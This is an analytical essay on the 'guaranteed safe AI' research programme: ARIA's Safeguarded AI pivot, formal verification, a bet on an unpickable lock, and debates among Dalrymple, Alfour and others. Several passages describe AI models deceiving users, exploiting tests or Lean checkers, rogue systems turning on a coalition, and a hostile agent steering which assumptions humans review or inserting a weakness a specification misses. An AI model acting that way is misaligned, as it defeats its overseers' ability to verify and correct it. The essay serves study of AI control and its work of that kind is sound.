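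She concedes more of the charge in her other reply, that verified infrastructure would make society more resilient. Of the several commenters who discussed this reply, one wrote that better software security would be great but is "not really an AI safety agenda", and later added that it could be part of one. Another answered that a safety plan may depend on a powerful, well-behaved AI system, and would fail if a hostile state stole a copy. That makes security necessary for such a plan, but a proof about a server does not guarantee how the AI system running on it will behave.

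ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) handled the step from narrow demonstrations to a general conclusion more carefully. It listed power grids, supply chains, clinical trials and 5G networks among the possible early demonstrations, and sought applications that could be worth billions of pounds if fully deployed. Success was supposed to produce a scientific consensus that AI with quantitative guarantees is a viable way to gain superhuman capabilities for managing physical systems under computer control. That conclusion is about the same kind of system as the demonstrations, so Hatfield-Dodds's charge is much weaker against it. This narrower scope also means that even complete success would provide little evidence about general-purpose assistants.

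### One layer among several

In the same thread, Quinn Dougherty, who writes a newsletter about the field, questioned the name "guaranteed-safe". Dougherty had described GS AI in a short talk as a source of "swiss cheese", safety engineers' image for a set of defences that each have holes, so that an accident happens only when the holes line up. If people accepted that description, Dougherty wrote, the name was a misnomer, because a guarantee does not suggest holes.

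Ammann replied that this was not how she thought of GS AI. Dougherty was surprised, because Ammann's post says that GS AI is no panacea, and argued that anything short of a panacea is swiss cheese. Another participant suggested that Ammann saw only the wider portfolio of safety methods as layered, with GS AI as one part of it.

A defence that covers only some threats is different from one that covers them imperfectly, so Ammann can say that GS AI has a limited scope without admitting that it can fail within that scope. But in her own post she recommends a runtime monitor in case the world model is wrong, so she does allow for failures within the scope. Dougherty has the stronger argument if "guarantee" refers to the world. Ammann can keep the word if it refers only to the model, though few people outside the field will understand it that way.

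The benefit of adding a safeguard to a proof depends on which assumptions the two share. Suppose a proof's assumptions fail in one case in 100, and a separate safeguard prevents harm in nine out of ten of those cases. Harm then occurs in one case in 1,000. If the safeguard relies on the same faulty assumptions as the proof, it may not prevent harm in any of those cases.

Dougherty still thinks that verification has a special role among the layers. With proofs about every module and every connection between modules, errors can remain only in how well the world model fits the world and how well the specification fits what people need. In *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025), Dougherty calls an individual module "cheddar" but the overall security of a system swiss cheese, and complains that earlier position papers caused problems by taking the opposite stance. An AI safety researcher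 had given a modest example of what a single module can contribute, saying "my survival plan routes through SSH a lot." The researcher wanted someone to make sure that SSH, a program for logging in to distant computers securely, was not broken.

According to a more pessimistic footnote in the same essay, usable specifications exist mainly for pure functions, which take an input and return a result, and verifying programs with other effects is far-future technology. The proof of xv6 has since made that judgement outdated, because a kernel has to write to disks, print to a screen and survive power failures. But the proof does not refute the essay's main point, since the theorem still relies on a model of the processor.

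Omohundro does not accept the layered view. According to another footnote, he told Dougherty by email that he would rather try to close the gap between specification and world than fully embrace defence in depth. Dougherty has since renamed the newsletter, once named after guaranteed safe AI, to *AI Security via Formal Methods*, a more modest name that fits the evidence better. In 2026 Dougherty wrote that safety engineering in Leveson's style suits security projects, such as highly secure data centres, better than it suits alignment, the attempt to give AI systems the right aims.

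### A bet on an unpickable lock

Goldhaber and Omohundro's list of projects included a provably unpickable mechanical lock. Designers would simulate locks and ways of picking them, then verify a design against every attack in the model. In an ordinary lock, the same parts sense the key's shape and check whether it is right, so a lockpicker can feel for the correct position of each part. Omohundro suggested separating the two functions so that no information about the correct key reaches the side an attacker can touch.

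Hatfield-Dodds called the lock a "beautifully compact crux" for the whole approach. He predicted that either nobody would attempt it or it would fail in design, manufacture or use, and he offered to bet on this at ten to one. Omohundro declined, saying he was arguing that such projects should happen, not predicting that they would. Goldhaber accepted, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

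Under the terms, Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if nobody has produced a formally verified design whose proof rules out mechanical picking, or if fewer than three consistent copies exist. The design must allow at least 1,000 different secure keys, and the lockpickers must be able to study it in advance. If the lock exists by then, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick it, for example in an open challenge at the hacker conference Defcon. Goldhaber wins if credible attempts fail, and Hatfield-Dodds wins if one succeeds. If nobody makes a credible attempt, or it remains unclear whether anyone made the locks, each gives half of his stake to charity. Goldhaber first objected to requiring three copies because he thought even one would be an important experiment, but he agreed after Hatfield-Dodds pointed out that someone might damage a single lock during a challenge.

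Other commenters found the gap in the specification. One asked whether a custom device counts as a pick, and joked about a robot arm that takes the key from Hatfield-Dodds's pocket. Another asked about an electronic key that can sense the lock and change its shape. Omohundro accepted that every security claim is relative to a specified class of attackers. Hackaday's *Defeating The [Works By Design]’s Unpickable Lock* (2026) covers the defeat of a lock that had been called unpickable without any such proof. A commenter there argued that operating any lock must cause some measurable change inside it, such as a sound or a shift in weight, which a patient attacker could detect. If so, Omohundro's separation may be incomplete in a physical lock even if it is perfect in a model that contains only the moving parts.

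Ignoring the neutral outcome, the bet was worth taking if Goldhaber had at least a one in 11 chance of winning, about 9 per cent. He later put his chance below 10 per cent, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and none had. He did not concede, because he was unsure how much AI might speed up the work. As of early December 2026, with less than four weeks left, no verified lock appears to have been announced, so Hatfield-Dodds is very likely to win.

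That would support his charge of vaporware more than his claim that the approach cannot work, because nobody seems to have tried to build the lock and failed. Still, two years after a leading proponent proposed the lock, supporters cannot point to a prototype, even though it should be among the easiest physical objects to verify. A lock is small, people design it from scratch, and its job is easy to describe in words.

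## Who must use it: universal adoption and the change of plan at ARIA

A gatekeeper restrains only the AI systems that people use it on, so a proof about one company's system does nothing to restrain another company's. How much this matters depends on the danger people want to prevent.

Suppose 20 developers each run a powerful AI system, and each system independently has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by accident in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

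1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18 per cent.

Every extra developer that adopts a gatekeeper helps to prevent accidents. If ten developers install gatekeepers that remove their share of the risk, the chance of an accident falls to about 10 per cent. If 19 do, it falls to 1 per cent.

Deliberate misuse is different because someone who wants help with a biological weapon can try one developer after another. Gatekeepers on 19 systems achieve little if a twentieth is just as capable and has none. If its developer also publishes the model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy, and no later agreement can recall it.

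### What each camp needs from outsiders

| Camp | What outsiders have to do | What happens if one of them refuses |
|---|---|---|
| World-model camp, in its original plan | Everyone with enough computing power to build dangerous AI agrees to use gatekeepers | The refuser's AI acts without one |
| Hardware camp | Manufacturers and owners put secure chips in all AI hardware and dangerous machines | An unguarded machine can still do the harm |
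| Bayesian camp | Each developer runs a trusted checker beside its AI | That developer's AI acts unchecked |
| Component camp | Operators replace weak software with verified software | The refuser stays vulnerable, as do those who depend on it |

The component camp's approach depends least on wide adoption, because a hospital that installs verified software is safer even if no other hospital does. By contrast, a developer that accepts a strict gatekeeper bears the cost of a benefit shared by the whole world. That cost could be very large, since Dalrymple estimates that only 5 to 12 per cent of GDP comes from tasks that would suit the strictest arrangement.

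The hardware camp doesn't have to persuade every owner, because few companies make advanced AI chips. But this approach works only while nobody outside the agreement can make comparable chips. A developer can install the Bayesian camp's guardrail on its own, without a treaty. It can also choose how much risk the guardrail allows, and a company that loses customers whenever its AI refuses a request has a reason to allow more.

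In the May 2026 version of Dalrymple's programme thesis, Ammann writes that a proof's value depends on which parties are willing to act on it. A regulator who receives a proof from a vendor needs good reason to believe that it applies to the system being sold, and the vendor may want to provide that assurance without revealing trade secrets. Cryptographic methods exist for parts of this problem, but Ammann thinks they need more work before they suit proofs of this size.

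### A demonstration meant to win over the world

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme has been the main test of whether building a working "gatekeeper", an AI that keeps other AI agents within agreed limits, could lead to an agreement to use one. Dalrymple published the programme's first thesis in February 2024. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) described a gatekeeper for agents that, for example, balance an electricity grid or improve a clinical trial.

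The plan was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Governments and companies would then see that they could get much of AI's benefit without the danger, and agree to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution in 2026 that all his work from 2022 to 2025 had assumed such coordination, with every player that had enough computing power to be dangerous using his method or an equivalent one.

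A successful demonstration could have removed the objection that gatekeepers are impractical, but the incentive to do without them would have remained. A company that earns its money from a general-purpose assistant would learn from a verified power grid that gatekeepers work for power grids, but not whether they would work for its own product.

### The £18 million award

The programme had three parts: mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. In June 2025 Dalrymple's team called for proposals, offering the entire machine-learning budget, £18 million, to a single British non-profit organisation. The organisation would run a secure facility that contained frontier AI while people used it to produce narrower applications with mathematical guarantees.

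The grant conditions show how seriously the team took governance. Companies and universities could not hold the grant themselves, but they could set up a separate non-profit to hold it. Applicants needed promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders, and a board whose only mission was to ensure that the technology served humanity. They could write up to 40 pages about the organisation but only 10 about the technical work. They also had to explain how they would cooperate with other countries and leading AI companies without encouraging a race.

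The work was due to begin in early 2026, but ARIA stopped the selection. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple published on 28 November, gives the reasons. The last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, had also exceeded expectations. He now thought that many of the abilities the new organisation was supposed to develop would soon appear without it, and that he would more likely than not have chosen no team. When he mentioned this to colleagues, ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" and the chief executive quickly agreed. Dalrymple recalled that this happened close to the application deadline, which the call had set for 1 October.

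ARIA had already funded a first phase that gave up to five teams three and a half months to prepare full proposals. The website of Dalrymple's old programme now describes the whole machine-learning part as cancelled "as part of a strategic pivot". The £18 million went to the mathematical tools.

These reasons justify dropping the technical research better than they justify dropping the organisation. AI companies were always likely to build models that could write proofs, because such models are useful and profitable. They were much less likely to create an independent non-profit that kept frontier AI in a container. Dalrymple expects the companies to develop strong enough security because they fear espionage, but that security would not give outsiders a say in how the companies use the AI.

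His new candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall. Connections in power grids, water systems and air traffic control that once ran on dedicated wires now cross the internet, where attackers can reach them. He also hoped that AI companies would train their models with the programme's tools. A proof has to cover every case, so a proof checker should be harder for a model to cheat than a set of tests.

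This gave AI companies a selfish reason to adopt the tools, which the gatekeeper plan had not done. But a company can train a model to write proofs without agreeing to deploy it only behind a proof checker. Dalrymple has also become more cautious about the training. In The Cognitive Revolution he urged companies not to reward models for passing tests, and warned that more capable models would probably find ways to exploit even strict checking in Lean.

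### Cybersecurity and the thesis of May 2026

ARIA then cancelled the planned call for applications in physical systems such as power grids, let the existing projects finish, and turned mainly to cybersecurity. Under the original timetable, the programme would have chosen two to four application areas in July 2026 and delivered products or pilot projects by the end of 2027.

ARIA's explanation, on the website of Dalrymple's old programme, bears directly on the plan for a consensus. The applications were supposed to demonstrate a much less risky way of supplying AI than a general-purpose chat service. This approach assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, but ARIA wrote that rapid progress had proved the assumption false. Once people can get a dangerous capability without controls on access, a safer source no longer keeps it from those who would misuse it.

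Dalrymple announced his departure in April 2026 and became a technical adviser. Ammann, who had worked on the programme since before it began, succeeded him as director. The contracts for the mathematical tools did not change.

Her thesis followed in May and gave two reasons for the new direction: AI had advanced faster than expected, and "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow" had become less likely. The programme would therefore concentrate on making society more resilient. Ammann still hopes that verified systems in real use will change what engineers, safety researchers and standards bodies believe is achievable. This is now one of three kinds of impact she hopes for, along with the verified systems themselves and tools that others can build on.

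By September 2026, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the programme had moved from a research area called Mathematics for Safe AI to one called Trust Everything, Everywhere. Cybersecurity teams could apply for funding on a rolling basis.

### Why Dalrymple gave up on a slowdown

Dalrymple had gone further than his programme. In January 2026 he discussed his views in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* with Vals, a pseudonymous board member of the French Centre for AI Safety. He recalled speaking strongly for international governance at Bletchley Park in 2023, but said he now saw little hope in it because political interest in AI safety had declined, openly published models were improving, and China was making progress in chip production.

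A few months later, his main argument was about chips. At the end of 2025, Reuters had reported a large Chinese effort to end the country's dependence on ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. Dalrymple argued that the effort ruins the chances of a slowdown even if it fails, because China's leaders have enough reason to believe it will succeed. The effort is also a problem for the hardware camp, because guard processors restrain only the chips that contain them.

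His other reason is that AI now seems less dangerous to those who would have to agree. Suppose a government believes that an unrestricted race has a probability *p* of ending in catastrophe. It also believes that under a slowdown agreement, a rival would secretly cheat and win with probability *q*. If it considers these outcomes equally bad and ignores everything else, it will prefer the agreement only if

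*p* > *q*.

If *q* is 20 per cent, a government that estimates *p* at 50 per cent will want the agreement, and one that estimates *p* at 5 per cent will race. Every improvement in alignment lowers *p*, so making AI safer can make a slowdown harder to negotiate.

The comparison also shows how Dalrymple could be wrong. If inspections cut *q* to 2 per cent, the agreement would be attractive again even with *p* at 5 per cent. The hardware that he and Ammann helped to design was meant to support this kind of verification. But he now stresses that a state can hide a data centre under a mountain, and that AI development, unlike a nuclear test, sends no signal through the ground or the air.

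He still considers the original method technically feasible. But in 2022 he expected it to take five to ten years, and he believes it would have to be ready now to prevent the deployment of a dangerous superintelligence. He also thinks some agreements remain possible that wouldn't require the United States or China to stop competing, such as one in which both stop publishing the weights of their most capable models and offer them only behind filters that block dangerous requests.

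### A coalition of AI systems

Dalrymple now expects both rogue AI systems and a large number of aligned ones. He wants the aligned systems to form a coalition against the rogue ones, and thinks this is possible only if they can prove things to each other. His programme's tools would therefore serve AI systems as well as people. One system could send another a program with a proof, and the recipient would check the proof before running the program. He imagines the coalition supporting itself by writing business software and also producing verified operating systems for everyone.

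Even a rogue system can write a correct program and prove it correct, and the recipient can use the program safely if the specification covers everything that matters. Proofs of this kind therefore make it safer to deal with strangers, but the coalition needs some other way to tell which strangers are aligned and belong in it.

Dalrymple does not expect every member to be reliable. If 20 AI systems work together and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of turning against the group on a given day, he argued, a majority never will. That is correct if the systems fail independently, since the chance that at least 11 of them turn on the same day is about 2 × 10⁻²⁸. But suppose they share a flaw that has a one-in-1,000 chance each day of turning all 20 at once. The chance that this happens within a year is

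1 − 0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 31 per cent.

He therefore wants a diverse coalition led by 5 to 31 centres of power. He thinks giving the systems different system prompts, the standing instructions that shape a model's character, is probably enough, though he would also like them to have different weights. Different weights protect better, because copies of one model share any flaws it acquired in training. He admitted that his strategy also has a gap, since it doesn't explain how the coalition would start.

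### What the 5 per cent leaves out

In the January conversation with Vals, Dalrymple put the risk at 5 to 8 per cent and called it unacceptable. By the time of his interview on The Cognitive Revolution he put it below 5 per cent, which he divided into five dangers of roughly 1 per cent each:

- He is wrong that AI systems tend to become wise.
- Solar farms compete with agriculture for land until people can no longer feed themselves.
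- Someone uses AI to create an exceptionally deadly disease.
- A country attacks with a military AI in the mistaken belief that it has the advantage.
- Two powerful coalitions, both mostly good but oddly violent, go to war.

Separately, he saw a 20 to 30 per cent chance of a somewhat dystopian but not catastrophic concentration of power. He also considers it inevitable that biological humans will gradually lose their power to AI, and that they will have none in a hundred years. He does not think this is necessarily bad, so he does not include it in the 5 per cent. For anyone who would count it as a catastrophe, his forecast is close to 100 per cent.

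### Alfour's dissent

Dalrymple's optimism depends on his belief that recent language models have learned a "natural abstraction" of good, a concept that different minds would arrive at independently, much as the ancient Babylonians and Chinese arrived at the same solution to quadratic equations. He used to worry that AI could become very capable without absorbing any human values, because systems like AlphaGo Zero had learned to play Go better than any human without studying human games.

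Gabriel Alfour and Dalrymple debated this claim in January 2026 in *Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* Alfour, who has trained many language models, argued that neither people nor AI systems have discovered a natural abstraction of good. If morality were like integration in mathematics, he said, it would have an agreed definition and whole classes of solved problems, but people still disagree about questions such as abortion and embryo selection. Dalrymple answered that mathematicians could calculate the area of a circle many centuries before anyone defined an integral.

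Alfour's practical objection was that the models regularly lie to him. Dalrymple agreed that models in 2026 often deceive their users. He blamed hostile system prompts and training that rewards a model for completing coding tasks. He compared the models to a student who understands calculus but still makes mistakes in an exam, and will improve with practice. Alfour replied that nobody has meaningful data on what Claude Opus would do with more power, and he expected that giving it more "would go terribly".

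They also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Dalrymple relies heavily on long conversations with the models. Alfour thinks such conversations change what a person finds convincing, and that intelligence doesn't protect anyone from this. Dalrymple partly conceded the point, saying he would have stayed away from language models if his priority had been to protect his own judgement. He also cited experiments in which models trained to write insecure code became malicious in unrelated ways, and reasoned that good conduct should spread in the same way.

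According to *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform*, either the models had fooled one of the people who best understood the danger, or researchers had basically solved the technical problem of alignment. A commenter there raised a third possibility, that current models could be as good as Dalrymple thinks but provide little evidence about later models built differently.

Alfour has the stronger argument on the most important question here, because a model can show in conversation that it understands morality and still act badly when it has something to gain. Dalrymple accepts that current models sometimes do this. Their views on critical systems were similar. Alfour would not use the models there, and Dalrymple would "definitely not" do so "without requiring them to use formal verification tools".

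### Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Omohundro

Other leading proponents have continued to plan for AI that people cannot trust. Bengio's paper of July 2026, written half a year after Dalrymple's dialogues, is largely about preventing a network from developing its own aims and lying about harm. In October 2025, he and Russell signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, organised the statement. The ban would be the kind of worldwide restraint that Dalrymple no longer expects.

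Tegmark still presented proofs as a route to controllable superintelligence in November 2025, although his main project in 2026, verifying Signal, does not depend on any such agreement. Omohundro wrote in January 2025 that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe. He wrote this a year before Dalrymple made his new case in public, so he was not replying to it.

### Reliance on aligned AI

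Dalrymple designed the original method for AI that might be hostile. The May 2026 thesis still assumes that nobody has to trust AI agents blindly, but Ammann adds that how much leverage people can get from them "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are".

Trust in the AI agents matters for the work around the proof. Ammann wants agents to help people write specifications, find hidden assumptions and decide which parts of a huge project deserve people's attention, so that a small human team can oversee a much larger number of agents. Checking the proof itself doesn't require this trust, because a sound proof checker rejects a false proof whatever the author's intentions.

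Suppose AI agents draft a model with 1,000 assumptions, and people have time to check 100 of them at random. If the agents have made ten honest mistakes, people will find at least one about 65 per cent of the time, which would warn them to look further. A hostile agent needs only one false assumption, and people will find it 10 per cent of the time. If the hostile agent chooses which 100 assumptions people check, they will never find the false one. An honest agent could make the 100 checks far more effective than a random sample by choosing the most doubtful assumptions. People who cannot tell whether an agent is honest or hostile have to check all 1,000 assumptions themselves.

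The guarantee can therefore remain valid even if the AI is hostile, but people have to do much more of the work than they would with aligned AI. If they let an AI they believe is aligned do more of it, their confidence in the specification depends partly on their confidence in that AI. If they are wrong about the AI, the specification can omit the harm that matters even though every proof passes the checker.

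The change of plan also removed protections other than the proof. The £18 million organisation would have kept its AI in a secure facility, and ARIA is no longer funding such a facility. The limit of one bit per answer also cannot apply when agents write entire operating systems, so a hostile agent could choose a version with a weakness that the specification does not cover.

These omissions are reasonable if the agents are as well-behaved as Dalrymple believes. They also mean that the programme needs far less from the rest of the world. A water company can install a verified firewall without waiting for an international agreement. If 80 of 100 water companies do so, a rogue AI system can still attack the other 20, but the 80 are better protected than before.

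Ammann treats the agents' behaviour as an open question. Her team is monitoring whether alignment methods keep working as AI becomes much more capable, and whether to assume that frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". The 2024 design did not need that assumption, because it treated the AI as unsafe.
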